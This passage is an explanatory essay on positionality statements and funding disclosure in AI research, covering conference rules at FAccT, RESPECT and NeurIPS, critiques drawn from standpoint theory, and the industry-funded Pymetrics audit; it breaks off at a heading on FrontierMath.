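# Positionality statements and affiliation disclosure in AI research papers

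## What is a positionality statement, and why do researchers write one?

A positionality statement is a passage in a research paper where the authors say how their backgrounds and experiences bear on the work. Qualitative social scientists have long written them. In recent years the practice has spread into computing, especially human-computer interaction (HCI, the study of how people use computers) and research on the social effects of AI. The main HCI conference is CHI, and a leading venue for research on AI's social effects is the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

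For example, Septiandri, Constantinides and colleagues (2023) open the methods section of *WEIRD FAccTs* with a four-sentence positionality statement. The FAccT paper measures how heavily the conference's papers rely on people from Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic ("WEIRD") countries. They write that understanding a researcher's positionality is "essential to demystifying our lens" on the data. They place the paper in the United Kingdom in the twenty-first century, describe themselves as mainly academic and industry researchers, and identify as males from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy. Then they list their shared fields, including HCI, privacy, software engineering and urbanism.

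The main result is that 84% of the 128 papers the researchers analysed drew only on participants from Western countries, and 63% only on participants from the United States. A reader who wonders whether the researchers' backgrounds skewed these numbers would look for judgement calls, and there are several. For example, the researchers took their list of Western countries from Samuel Huntington's *The Clash of Civilizations*, which leaves out Turkey, Japan and Chile. They also counted a reused dataset once for every paper that used it, so the 1,000 people in a German credit dataset became 13,000 because 13 papers had used it. Counted this way, Americans made up 93.6% of all participants. Nothing in the positionality statement connects with either choice. By the researchers' own classification, two of their four home countries are Western and two are not, so it is hard to say which direction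 of bias a reader should expect.

The reader learns more from other parts of the paper. The authors say they repeated the counting to motivate the community to consider under-represented countries, which is better evidence of what they hoped the study would do than their nationalities are. The byline gives their employer, Nokia Bell Labs, and they published their dataset, so sceptics can check the count. The positionality statement is useful to someone who wonders whether the team knows life outside the West, but the reader has to guess how that knowledge affected the work.

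### Four things an author can disclose

The example already mixes several kinds of information, and it helps to have separate names for them.

Social position is a person's place in society: nationality, gender, race, class, disability and, on most accounts, profession. A funding disclosure states who paid for the work and, in fuller forms, what part the funder played in it. Outside interests are an author's other ties, such as a second job, shares in a company or a seat on a board. A competing interest, or conflict of interest, is any tie that could make an author's judgement less reliable. Most competing interests are financial, and the funding of the paper itself can be one. Having one does not show that the author was biased. Commitments are an author's moral, political or ideological views that bear on a paper's conclusions, and a statement of commitments sets them out.

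In AI research, the argument about commitments is largely about effective altruism and longtermism. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good. It is a major source of money for AI safety, much of it through Open Philanthropy, a funder renamed Coefficient Giving in late 2025. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. Its adherents often cite it as a reason to work on existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. A researcher may hold longtermist views without ever having taken a grant from an EA funder, or may live on such a grant and think longtermism is false.

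Positionality, broadly defined, includes a researcher's social position, experience and commitments, seen as shaping what they study and how. *Exploring Positionality in HCI*, by Singh, Dechant and colleagues, uses the term in roughly this way, to mean researchers' subjectivities, values and experiences. Two doctoral students writing in Inside Higher Ed also include beliefs, preferences about method, and biases. Under either definition, a positionality statement could mention the author's politics. The statement in *WEIRD FAccTs* covers only origin, gender, job and field.

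The difference matters to a reader because a funder usually has a visible stake in the result. If a company pays for a study of its own product, anyone can ask whether the result suits the company. An author's commitments also often suggest which result the author might prefer, but being from Cyprus mostly doesn't, at least until the author explains how it relates to the research question.

### Where the idea comes from

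The reasoning behind positionality statements long predates their use at AI conferences and began as an argument about objectivity. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argued against two views. The first was that a scientist can be a detached observer who sees everything from no particular place, which Haraway called the "god trick". The second was strong social constructionism, which holds that scientific claims are only moves in a struggle for power. Haraway had found this view useful against hostile science but had grown nervous about it, partly because it gave feminists another excuse not to learn physics. Haraway also rejected relativism, because claiming to stand everywhere equally is a way to avoid standing anywhere in particular, and is therefore another form of the god trick.

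Haraway's answer was a metaphor of vision. A dog's eye, an insect's eye and a satellite camera each pick up some things and miss others because of how they work, and the same is true of researchers. When a claim comes from an identifiable position, other people can ask where the claimant stood, what instruments they used and what they could not see. Haraway called claims from no identifiable position irresponsible, because nobody can be held to account for them. "Situated" knowledge is accountable knowledge, and Haraway argued that objectivity consists in such knowledge rather than treating it as a humbler substitute.

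Haraway explicitly rejected the seemingly small step from there to asking authors to list their identities: "Identity, including self-identity, does not produce science; critical positioning does". People cannot see themselves directly, so what they say about themselves needs as much interpretation as any other testimony. Nobody is wholly one thing, either. Haraway preferred to start from the viewpoints of subjugated people, but warned that these viewpoints are not "innocent" and also need critical examination.

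Harding (1993), in *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, turned the argument into something closer to a method. Standpoint theory holds that people's social location shapes what they can know. Its motivating idea, according to Wylie (2003) in *Why Standpoint Matters*, is that people whom a society marginalizes may know some things better than more privileged people do. Harding takes an example from the sociologist Dorothy Smith. Women did most of the work of looking after bodies and homes, which freed men in the ruling groups to work with abstractions. The better the women did it, the less those men saw it as work, and the men's theories treated it as part of "nature". Someone who starts from the women's lives will readily ask why one group gets this work and what follows for the economy and the state. Harding claims only that marginal lives supply better questions, and the answers may lie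 elsewhere.

Harding argues that ordinary scientific objectivity is too weak. When different teams repeat an experiment, differences in their values show up as differences between their reports, which scientists are fairly good at removing, but values that every team shares go undetected. *WEIRD FAccTs* provides an example. If most teams in a field test their methods on the same few American datasets, replication within the field will not reveal what is peculiar to Americans. Harding's remedy, "strong objectivity", requires scientists to examine themselves and their community as critically as they examine their subject matter. This examination, which Harding calls "strong reflexivity", has to start with the choice of problem, because the usual rules of method apply only after somebody has framed a hypothesis. Reflexivity in general means examining how one's own position affects one's research,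 whether or not one publishes the result.

Very little of this resembles a paragraph of biography. Standpoint theory addresses what whole communities take for granted, and Harding even says that "personal fingerprints are not the problem standpoint theory is intended to address". Harding thinks the most critical study of a scientific community has to start from the perspective of people it has marginalized. The researcher doesn't have to be one of them. Harding points out that Hegel analysed the relation of master and slave from the slave's side without being a slave. By this measure, the results of *WEIRD FAccTs*, which expose a habit of the whole conference, come closer to strong reflexivity than the paper's positionality statement does.

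Bardzell and Bardzell (2011), in *Towards a feminist HCI methodology*, brought these ideas into HCI. Researchers there had begun to work on sustainability and on technology for poorer countries, which gave them moral as well as scientific aims. Bardzell and Bardzell proposed learning from feminist philosophers of science, who had already studied how objectivity, values, the interpretation of data and social consequences relate to one another. Ten years later, Liang, Munson and Kientz (2021) wrote about the tensions in HCI research with marginalized people, including those over whether researchers belong to the group they study and whether to disclose that. By then, attention had shifted somewhat from Harding's communities towards the individual researcher, which may have shaped the statements that authors now publish.

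### From reflection to publication

Defenders of positionality statements tend to rely on three claims: that a researcher's position affects the research, that reflecting on that position improves the research, and that publishing the reflection helps readers. Someone could accept any one of these claims and doubt the others.

The easiest claim to accept is that a researcher's position affects the research, at least the choice of questions. How much it affects the results depends on the kind of work. In an interview study, participants respond to the person interviewing them, but the validity of a proof doesn't depend on who checks it. Even in fieldwork, the obvious categories may be the wrong ones. Sarah Moser, a white Canadian graduate student in Indonesia, found that villagers judged her more by her social skills and her interest in local events than by her nationality, class or gender,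 according to an article in Inside Higher Ed.

The benefit of reflection is plausible but less certain. The same authors cite David Takacs, a law professor, for the view that training in reflexivity helps researchers to separate what they "know" from what they "see". But Rose, in *Situating knowledges*, accepted the feminist case that all knowledge is situated, tried to apply it to an interview project, and wrote the article "from a sense of failure". This is roughly what one should expect given Haraway's doubts about self-knowledge. Rose did not abandon reflexivity, and closed by suggesting a different model of it that gives more weight to the uncertainties of research practice.

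Even if a researcher's position matters and reflecting on it works, publishing the reflection may not help anyone. A researcher who reflects might rewrite the interview questions, bring in a collaborator who knows the community, or drop a hypothesis. Those changes already improve the paper, and a paragraph on the researcher's nationality adds nothing to that improvement. Readers gain from the paragraph only if the researcher has correctly judged how their position affected the work, and reports that effect as well as the position. Readers must also be able to use the information, for example to discount a finding or look harder at one coding decision. The Inside Higher Ed article more or less grants that researchers can reflect without publishing. It recommends that scholars in all disciplines publish statements, and expresses hope that those who don't will at least practise reflexivity.

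There are two decent ways to close the gap. First, having to publish a statement may make authors reflect. Wonkhe's *Positionality statements are relevant for all research* reports a similar argument, that statements support ethical research by encouraging ongoing reflection on power, responsibility and possible harm. This could be true even if nobody read the statements, but then an editor could get the same benefit by asking authors the questions privately. Second, a statement may help people who want to repeat a study elsewhere. The Inside Higher Ed authors note that an ethnographer may begin as an outsider to a community and become closer to an insider during fieldwork. Anyone planning a similar study would want to know that, but they would need an account of that researcher's relationship with those participants, which is much more specific than a list of identities.

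### Who gets to read it: the rules at FAccT and RESPECT

Whether a statement can inform anyone also depends on when it appears, and ACM FAccT's organisers have changed their minds about that. In their 2024 call for papers, they "strongly" encouraged authors to describe the ethical concerns they had dealt with, reflect on how their background and experiences shaped the work, and consider the adverse impact it might have. Authors who covered all three could use one page beyond the 14-page limit, so those who needed the space for ethics had a reason to write about positionality even if they had little to say about it. Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025) report that use of the statements rose dramatically.

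The 2024 rules required submissions to be anonymous, with no names, affiliations or obvious identifying statements, but the organisers did not tell authors to withhold a positionality statement that might identify them. Four men from Indonesia, Cyprus, Iran and Italy who work together in Britain, for example, would not be hard to identify.

The rule changed for the 2025 conference. The organisers released a new author guide in October 2024, with ACM FAccT's *Announcing the FAccT 2025 Call for Papers* (2024). In the version last updated in April 2025 (ACM FAccT, 2025), the positionality statement is one of several closing sections that authors "may include", and they no longer have to cover a fixed set of topics to get the extra page. In both the guide and that year's call, the organisers told authors to leave the positionality statement out of the anonymous submission. Statements on ethics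 and adverse impact could stay in.

In March 2026 ACM FAccT (2026) kept this rule and added a link to a blog post on the tradeoffs of writing positionality statements. Its guide for the 2027 conference, updated in August 2026, is slightly looser and not quite consistent. In the section on positionality statements, the organisers ask authors to omit one from the anonymous submission only if it might identify them. In the paragraph on anonymity, they still list positionality statements among the sections to leave out, so a cautious author will omit it. Positionality statements remain optional, but a statement on the use of generative AI is compulsory at submission, and the organisers may reject a paper without review if its authors fail to disclose such use. The organisers say they require this disclosure to help reviewers, so they are evidently willing to make a disclosure compulsory when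 they want reviewers to have it.

Reviewers at ACM FAccT don't see positionality statements, so the statements can't help them catch flaws before publication. Readers of the published papers do see them, and FAccT set no limit on their length in the final versions of 2026 papers. Any benefit at FAccT therefore comes through those readers, or earlier, through the effect that writing the statement has on the author.

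RESPECT, an ACM conference on equity in computing and computing education, lists a positionality statement among the parts of every type of paper in its 2026 call. In a research paper, the statement comes between the research questions and the methods, where it might help explain the methods. In *RESPECT AI Statement*, a policy drafted for the conference, Medina-Kim justifies the requirement on the grounds that all knowledge is socially situated. This is Haraway's premise, and it supports a requirement to publish a statement only when combined with the further claims about reflection and readers.

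ACM RESPECT's *Reviewers* asks reviewers to judge whether the positionality statement is of high quality and whether the authors have explained how their identities influenced what they did, how they did it and what came of it. Reviewers are also asked how close the authors are to the people they study, in the spirit of the disability movement's slogan "Nothing about us, without us". A bare list of countries and fields would do badly by these criteria because it doesn't explain how the authors' position affected their work, which *WEIRD FAccTs* also leaves out. ACM RESPECT wants submissions fully anonymised, so authors have the odd task of describing themselves in enough detail to satisfy a reviewer without being recognisable. Because the statement counts towards acceptance, they also have some reason to write what they think a reviewer would like.

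## Do positionality statements work, and what do critics object to?

Nobody has shown that positionality statements improve research or help readers judge it. Glessmer (2024) reports in *Reading up on the purpose, pros and cons of positionality statements* that Patricia Nayna Schwerdtle, a critic of the practice, told *Science* in 2023 that it was "amazing" how far the statements had spread without such evidence. Glessmer, who has written such statements, looked for evidence and concluded that "nobody really knows". Researchers have read published statements and asked authors about them. These studies show whether the statements give readers anything they could use, but they can't show whether writing one improved a paper.

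### What authors actually write

Schroeder, Pareek and Barocas (2025), in *Disclosure without Engagement*, read every positionality statement published at FAccT from 2018 to 2024. They recorded which aspects of identity authors disclosed and how far they explored how those aspects might have affected the research. They found some thoughtful statements, but also a pattern of authors disclosing identities without saying anything about their effect. The statement in *WEIRD FAccTs* is an example of this pattern.

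Schroeder and colleagues also noticed that authors reflected little on working in industry. The omission is strange, because a job at a company that builds AI is one of the easier facts about an author to connect with a result. An author with such a job might avoid questions that would embarrass the employer, or might have access to systems that outsiders can't study.

They also found that some authors use identity to excuse what are really choices of method. A paper outside their sample shows how hard this can be to judge. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025), a review of how computing researchers use imagined futures, describes its reviewers as a "predominantly non-BIPOC team" (BIPOC stands for Black, Indigenous and people of colour). It gives this as the reason they reported how marginalised communities use the method, avoided prescriptive analysis, and quoted directly where appropriate.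 This is better than most statements because it tells readers what the team did differently. But whether a review analyses a group of papers or only reports them should depend on the review's purpose, not the reviewers' ethnicity. If the team held back criticism that it would have made of other papers, the review is less useful to readers.

Singh and colleagues reviewed the statements in 11 years of CHI papers and surveyed 75 HCI researchers. They also found that authors seldom discuss how their position influenced the research, and that researchers often see the statements as box-ticking. The statements are more common in more sensitive areas of research. The survey is small, and its respondents may care about positionality more than most researchers do, but its results are consistent with the published statements.

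Positionality statements are also uncommon in related fields. De Sousa, de Souza Santos and Gama (2024), in *Integrating Positionality Statements in Empirical Software Engineering Research*, searched 131 papers on diversity in software engineering, published up to May 2020, and found no use of the word "positionality". One paper had a section headed "Position Statement", and four others addressed positionality indirectly. They also cite a review of 88 papers on privacy and marginalised groups, only 23% of which had a statement. Most of those statements were brief and didn't discuss any effect on the research.

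Similar disclosures can differ in usefulness, depending on whether they address a specific doubt about the results. In one of the software engineering papers, on gender and perceived performance, the authors worried that they might have misread the responses, so they added that several researchers had evaluated the data and that the team included two women and two men. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) also gives its authors' genders (two men and one woman), along with their academic ranks, but connects neither to anything in the study.

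*Co-Constructing Alignment* (2026), a study of values in AI systems, goes further and names a likely error. It says the researchers learned to think about values mostly through academic discourse, which may have made them less sensitive to intuitive or non-academic ways of expressing values. A sceptical reader can therefore look for remarks by participants that the researchers might have passed over. The next sentence of the statement is less helpful. It says that most of the team identify as White Europeans and that this shapes how they prioritise values such as privacy and safety, but it doesn't say whether they gave those values too much weight or too little.

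A thin statement doesn't prove that the authors reflected thinly, but readers can't use whatever it leaves out.

### The case against publishing them at all

The best-known criticism of positionality statements is *Positionality and Its Problems*, which Savolainen, Casey, McBrayer and Schwerdtle published in Perspectives on Psychological Science in 2023. They argue that scholars should avoid them because credible ones are impossible to write, because science doesn't need them, and because they damage the norms that keep research impartial.

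Critics argue that a reliable positionality statement is impossible because authors describe their position from inside it. They can't declare biases they are unaware of, and their blind spots also affect which parts of their identity they think worth mentioning. In Glessmer's summary, the critics contrast this with financial conflicts of interest, where journals require specific disclosures because they consider the motive too strong to leave to an author's self-reflection.

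Haraway would have agreed with much of this. This argument is strong against statements in which authors claim to know how biased they are, but weaker against plain facts that bear on the study, such as not speaking the participants' language, because an author can report those without special self-knowledge. Karhulahti, Rohlfing and Cole (2024), in *Positionality statements in science*, give the example of a non-Korean researcher coding medical interviews from South Korea, who may miss signals that a Korean colleague would find obvious but may also see some meanings more clearly as an outsider. They treat such remarks as auxiliary hypotheses, meaning explicit guesses, made before the study, about how the researcher could affect the findings. Some of these guesses will be wrong, as with any other assumption.

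Karhulahti and colleagues add that readers can't be certain that authors have honestly reported their data exclusions either. The comparison is limited, because authors can publish their raw data for others to check but can't do the same for a self-examination. Karhulahti and colleagues are also defending a better practice than the usual one, in which an author can write the statement after seeing the results and choose the biographical details that suit them.

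*Positionality and Its Problems* argues that science doesn't need the statements. Every researcher is biased, it argues, and the remedy is open competition between researchers under shared rules, with transparent and rigorous methods. This works well when other people can redo the work, as they can with the count in *WEIRD FAccTs*. It works less well for ethnography, where the fieldnotes record only a small part of what the researcher saw and nobody can go back to collect the rest. Karhulahti and colleagues argue that the researcher is then part of the instrument, so readers need relevant details about the researcher just as they need to know the materials in a biology experiment. If so, the two sides disagree less than they seem to, because transparency about an interview study's methods would plausibly include who did the interviews.

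Harding worried that a collective process misses the assumptions everyone shares. This is a reason not to rely on competition alone, but it gives little support to positionality statements, because authors are unlikely to think of listing an assumption that everyone in their field takes for granted.

Critics who say positionality statements do harm are mainly concerned about peer review. A statement can reveal who the authors are, prompt reviewers to favour or disfavour certain groups, and tempt authors to exaggerate or even invent an identity that helps them get published. This objection has some force at RESPECT, where reviewers grade the statement, but hardly applies to FAccT, where they don't see it. According to Glessmer, the legal scholar Mark Massoud has asked why a published article should include a discussion that reviewers can do without. One answer is that FAccT (2026) also has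 authors withhold their competing interests from reviewers, and few people would want to keep those from readers.

In an opinion piece for UnHerd, Savolainen (2023) went further and wrote that the real purpose of the statements is to signal adherence to "social justice" ideology and loyalty to selected identity groups. This claim rests on a reading of published statements, which are poor evidence of motive. The survey at CHI suggests that authors write many of them as a formality.

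A more recent critique, *The Retreat to Positionality Statements* (Theory & Psychology, May 2026), examines the concept of positionality and the assumptions behind it. It says that authors use these statements to disclose "personal characteristics thought to influence their work". On that description, the practice assumes that the characteristics do influence the work, which may be false for a given author and study. Karhulahti and colleagues would probably agree. They say that authors shouldn't pick group identities as if from a shopping list, and should disclose only what is likely to affect the particular data. They also deny that the practice depends on standpoint theory or postmodernism. A researcher who follows Karl Popper, and thinks science advances through attempts to refute its claims, can use a positionality statement to expose one more assumption to criticism.

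### Stereotypes, and the closest thing to an experiment

People who favour reflexivity also have objections. Schroeder and colleagues worry that when authors disclose only an identity, readers will rely on stereotypes about how people from that group think.

The nearest experimental evidence comes from *When research is me-search* (Altenmüller, Lange and Gollwitzer, 2021), which reports two online experiments with 621 laypeople in total. Each participant read a short research proposal by a fictional Dr. Lohr. In the first experiment, the proposal was about how people react to queer colleagues at work, and Dr. Lohr said either that they were homosexual or that they were not. In the second, it was about perceptions of vegans, and Dr. Lohr either was or wasn't vegan. Participants then rated how trustworthy Dr. Lohr seemed and how credible they expected the findings to be.

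In the first experiment, Dr. Lohr scored a little higher on trust when presented as gay (4.92 against 4.66 on a six-point scale), with no significant difference in credibility. But participants with more favourable attitudes to LGBTQ issues expected the gay researcher's findings to be more credible, while those with less favourable attitudes expected them to be less credible. The vegan experiment produced the same split for both credibility and trust, and participants extended their judgement to the whole field of research on veganism. The effects were modest. Accounting for the split explained an extra 3 to 7% of the variation in ratings, depending on the measure.

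The participants hadn't seen any results, and within each experiment the proposed project was the same for everyone. So the disclosure seems to have prompted them to apply what they already felt about the topic. This counts against the idea that identity disclosures help readers correct for bias, since here they pushed readers with different attitudes in opposite directions.

The evidence from these experiments is limited. Most participants were students or graduates, about three quarters were women, and researchers reading a paper in their own field may react differently. Dr. Lohr always disclosed something, so the experiments don't show what happens when an author discloses nothing. Dr. Lohr also never explained how being gay or vegan might affect the research, so the experiments tested only bare disclosure, not the more thoughtful kind. There appears to be no experiment in which readers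 judged the same paper with and without a positionality statement.

### Who pays for disclosure

Positionality statements are riskier for some authors than for others. A white male professor who states his race and gender reveals only what his staff page already shows, but an author with a psychiatric diagnosis, or a gay author who has not come out at work, reveals something that they can't take back. According to Glessmer, Oswald (2024) objects in *Nature Human Behaviour* that journals and reviewers demand such statements without acknowledging their own power over authors, and that this can push people to out themselves or others. Massoud adds that writing the statement can bring back memories of assault or injustice, and that it can make a minority scholar's identity more important to readers than the scholar's theory. In *Positionality practices and dimensions of impact on equity research*,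 Secules, McCall and colleagues (2021) note that researchers with marginalised or hidden identities have more to consider before disclosing.

Scholars from marginalised groups seem to include positionality statements more often than anyone else, according to an Inside Higher Ed article, even though they have the most to lose by disclosing. The article cites this as part of an equity case for the practice. If everyone wrote one, a statement would no longer single out its author. But a universal requirement would still be much harder on some people than on others, and nobody could choose to stay silent.

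A common compromise is to disclose as a group. *Who Puts the "Social" in "Social Computing"?* (2024), a review of social computing research focused on neurodiversity, states that at least one of its authors identifies as neurodivergent. It adds that such disclosure can have negative consequences and "should not be universally required". For scholars who prefer not to give specifics, the University of Michigan's *Positionality Statements in Brief* recommends similar wording or a general phrase such as "I have lived experience in".

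Group wording protects a member of a large team fairly well and a sole author hardly at all. *Label from Somewhere* (2026), which asked data annotators (people who label examples for AI systems) to reflect on their own positions, warns that several individually harmless facts can together reveal a sensitive trait, even under a pseudonym. Research papers, by contrast, name their authors. Group wording also hides which author did the interviews or coded the data, and in interpretive work that may be what a reader most needs to know.

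Gani and Khan (2024), in *Positionality statements as a function of coloniality*, object to the confession of privilege. Writing about international relations, they argue that such declarations can harden assumed or imagined hierarchies between people, and that voicing a hierarchy advertises and reproduces it. For example, an author who confesses to being a privileged Western scholar reminds readers of the hierarchy and keeps the same place in it. *Thinking through the micro-politics of disclosure/exposure while researching race and gender* repeats a related charge, that the method was "founded for the white researcher", which would help to explain why it suits other researchers poorly.

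Critics fear that authors will confess in a positionality statement instead of changing anything. This is plausible, but it would be hard to establish without comparing what confessing and non-confessing authors do afterward, such as whom they cite and hire. The objection is also weaker when the statement reports a change, such as a new collaborator or a dropped research question.

### Alternatives to the identity list

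Most of these critics want authors to keep reflecting and to write down something other than their demographics. *Privacy Research with Marginalized Groups* (2022) suggests that a statement needn't include identity, and that in some cases researchers' political beliefs, disciplinary training and views about what counts as knowledge may matter more. Singh and colleagues would let authors decide what to include, provided it is consistent with the paper's methods, and they don't want anyone to treat a statement as a mark of rigour.

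In *Performing Rigor*, McDonald and Seberger (2026) propose shifting attention from the author to the analysis. They examined 919 ACM publications that cite a 2019 paper on inter-rater reliability, a measure of how closely people agree when they independently code the same material. They argue that identity disclosure and agreement scores can both become procedures that researchers follow instead of explaining how they interpreted their material. They propose "generative reflexivity", in which authors trace how they reached their interpretation. For instance, an author might report that the team first read a participant's joke as hostility to the software, but changed its mind after rereading an earlier answer. Researchers can report that step without outing themselves, and readers don't need to know anyone's gender to assess it.

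Jamieson, Govaart and Pownall (2023), in Glessmer's account, suggest that quantitative researchers can do something similar by preregistering their studies (publishing the plan before collecting data) and keeping a running log of decisions, such as why they excluded incomplete questionnaires. Karhulahti and colleagues see a use for positionality statements in registered reports, where reviewers assess the plan before the study begins and can still get it changed. For studies with hundreds of authors, they suggest a short multiple-choice survey of the authors' positions.

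Authors can also reflect in private. Secules and colleagues offer prompts on six parts of a study, from the choice of topic to the way researchers present themselves, and Cooper and colleagues (2024) recommend their own positionality tool whether or not the user plans to publish the answers. But in *Label from Somewhere*, prompts led some annotators to avoid the questions, made others uncomfortable, and sometimes produced reflection for show. Early pilots suggested that letting people define their identities entirely in their own words risked overwhelming them. Researchers examining their own project might do better than annotators, but nobody seems to have tested this.

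Schroeder and colleagues want FAccT to protect authors from the risks of disclosure, support researchers from fields with no tradition of reflexivity, and test whether measures meant to encourage reflexivity have any effect. A conference could run a simple version of this test by sending reflection prompts to a random half of the authors who register a paper, and asking readers who don't know which authors received the prompts to compare the methods sections.

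## What must authors disclose about money, and is disclosure enough?

A funding disclosure demands less of an author than a positionality statement does. An author can report a company's grant without special self-knowledge, and usually without revealing much about their private life. The disclosure also gives readers a better idea of which way to correct for possible bias. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) cites a review of nutrition research in which studies paid for entirely by industry were about seven times as likely to reach favourable conclusions as studies with no industry money.

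Sponsors can skew a literature even when each study is sound. Young, Katell and Krafft (2022), in *Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference*, point out that sponsored medical research can be rigorous, and that the skew comes partly from choices about which results to publish and how to interpret them. A reader who checks one paper's methods may therefore find nothing wrong. AI researchers have counted industry ties, but they don't seem to have counted how often results favour the funder, so for now readers who suspect such a skew in AI research have to rely on evidence from medicine.

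### What NeurIPS and FAccT ask for

Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has required authors to disclose funding and financial relationships in a *Funding Transparency Statement* if their paper is accepted. Authors must list any outside support for the work over the 36 months before submission, including donated hardware, cloud computing and programming help. They must also list financial relationships outside the work that someone could see as influencing what they wrote, such as a sabbatical at a company or a speaker's fee, however small. They add the statement to the final version, so reviewers never see it.

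NeurIPS still requires both disclosures in the final version (NeurIPS, 2026). Authors needn't repeat an employer that already appears as their primary affiliation. They must also keep a public career history, including part-time consulting, on the submission site. The organisers use the last three years of it to avoid assigning reviewers their colleagues' papers, but readers can look it up too.

NeurIPS asks authors to name their funders but not to describe what each funder did, so a company that donated some graphics cards and a company that edited the conclusions could be listed in the same way.

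FAccT went further for a while. In 2022, FAccT required authors to acknowledge funding that directly supported the work, and announced that a fuller disclosure would become compulsory in 2023. FAccT did make it compulsory that year. For each employer, funder or sponsor, authors had to state its role in at least five aspects of the paper:

- designing and conducting the study
- getting access to the data and collecting it
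- analysing and interpreting the data
- preparing, reviewing or approving the manuscript
- deciding to submit it

If a funder had no role, authors had to say so. They also had to list their financial interests over the previous 36 months, and the organisers told them to interpret "financial interests" broadly and include anything they were unsure about.

In one of FAccT's model statements, the legal department of an invented company, NewCo, reviews and approves its employees' manuscript and takes part in the decision to submit it. This disclosure is much more useful than the company's name alone on the byline, because it shows readers that the company could have stopped the paper. But if a company does stop a paper, readers never see a disclosure. The public knows about one such attempt because it failed. Young and colleagues cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a critical paper on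 large language models that Google tried to censor but that still appeared at FAccT.

The compulsory version seems to have lasted for one conference. The menu on FAccT's website lists a page on disclosing funding sources for 2022 and 2023, but not for 2024 or 2025. In the 2024 call for papers, the organisers strongly encouraged authors to write about their backgrounds but didn't mention funding. In 2025, they listed acknowledgements and competing interests among the sections that authors "may include", and the instructions for final versions contained no separate funding requirement. The sections are still optional in the 2027 guide, which describes a competing interests statement as covering authors' funding in general, dual affiliations and other outside interests. The organisers dropped the five aspects without giving a reason in either guide.

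FAccT, a conference that specialises in accountability, now requires less financial disclosure than NeurIPS. Positionality statements don't make up for this, because FAccT authors who write them seldom reflect on working in industry.

### The Pymetrics audit

FAccT tightened its rules in 2022, after some members complained in 2021 that authors didn't have to disclose funding. Those members also objected to audits that the audited companies had paid for and co-written. The best-known example is an audit of Pymetrics, a startup that sells software for screening job applicants.

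Applicants do a set of tasks, and a model scores them on how closely they resemble people who already do the job well. Pymetrics said it checked its models against the "four-fifths rule" in American employment guidelines. Under this rule, an employer should select people from each race, sex or ethnic group at no less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. If the software recommends half of the men who apply, for example, it has to recommend at least 40% of the women. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, a white paper by the four academic auditors (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues), reports that the company claimed to run this test on each model before using it, and to retrain models where necessary.

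Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' FAccT paper, *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describes an audit of Pymetrics' software by academics at Northeastern University. Pymetrics paid the university, gave the auditors access to its source code and details of its models, and agreed with them on a limited set of things to check. The auditors found that the software met the standard. Four of the paper's eight authors are the auditors, and the other four worked for Pymetrics. The company's chief executive is the last author, a position that computer scientists often reserve for the senior researcher.

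Readers could learn nearly all of this from the paper itself. Young and colleagues acknowledge that its authors were open about the funding, the relationship and the limits on the audit. The authors also wrote that Pymetrics contributed to the background, design and discussion but did not "alter any audit methods or results". That is close to what FAccT would require two years later, so a stricter disclosure rule would have added little.

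The auditors defend working this way by arguing that some checks are impossible without the company's help. On his page *Algorithm Audits*, Wilson distinguishes audits done without a company's permission from those done with its cooperation, and his group does both. An outsider can send test applications to a hiring system and compare the outcomes, but can't read its code to check whether the company does what it claims. For collaborative audits, the group tries to earn trust by being as transparent as possible.

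Young and colleagues reply that candour doesn't make the work independent. They think the paper would probably never have been submitted if it had contradicted the company's claims. This worry is reasonable even if every number in the paper is right, because it concerns the audits that readers never see. A contract that guarantees publication whatever the result would partly address it, if readers can find out what the contract says.

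The critics also object to the audit's scope. The auditors used the four-fifths rule as their test of fairness and didn't examine whether software like this shifts power from workers to employers, for instance by shielding employers from discrimination claims. I think disclosure helps more here than the critics allow, because a reader who knows the scope also knows what the auditors left out. But the company chose a test it already used internally, which was the one it was most likely to pass.

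The critics' case is strongest on how Pymetrics used the audit afterwards. The company advertised its product as "independently audited", but the auditors had privileged access to the system and a formal association with the company. The FAccT paper itself cites a definition of an external auditor that excludes both. The advertisement did not include the paper's funding disclosure, so an employer who read it, or an applicant whom the software rejected, would have had to find the paper to learn who paid for the audit.

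Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looks at early audits of hiring software and the incentives behind them, and concludes that audits alone won't produce accountability.

### A registry, and the conference's own sponsors

Young and colleagues want FAccT to go beyond disclosure by individual authors. They propose a registry of research funding for all of computing, run by the ACM and modelled on ORCID, which gives each researcher a permanent identifier. The registry would collect funding data over many years for labs, departments and institutions. Data stewards would manage what stays confidential, and the ACM would publish interactive charts of the rest.

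The proposed registry addresses a weakness of the current rules. Labs and departments often pool their money, so a doctoral student may not know which company's donation pays their stipend, and so can't disclose it. A registry would also spare authors from entering the same history for every paper, and it would reduce the risk to a researcher who would otherwise be alone in disclosing everything. The idea comes from medicine, where a committee of the US National Academies recommended a standard questionnaire that software could reformat for different institutions.

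A registry would still not show what a funder did on a particular paper. Readers would need something like FAccT's five aspects for that. The registry also would not have corrected the advertisement for Pymetrics. Its value to readers would depend on how much its stewards kept confidential, and the companies with the most to hide would presumably ask for the most confidentiality.

The critics' complaint extends to the conference itself. In 2022 FAccT's executive committee published its own members' funding and interests for the previous three years, following the same instructions as authors. *FAccT Sponsorship Policy Review* (Barocas and Hildebrandt, 2023) reported that the 2022 conference received $365,000 in sponsorship, which covered nearly half of its expenses, and that 71% of this money came from companies. A quarter of the 72 steering committee members had ties to companies that often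 sponsor conferences, yet the committee had voted to refuse money from Google and Meta that year.

Refusing all corporate money would be expensive. Registration fees brought in $187,000, but the venue, streaming and other essentials cost $386,500. Higher fees would keep out students and people from poorer countries. Barocas and Hildebrandt add that foundation money is also tied to industry, because many foundations spend fortunes made there and invest in the same companies that a conference might want to avoid.

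### FrontierMath, where the funder stayed hidden

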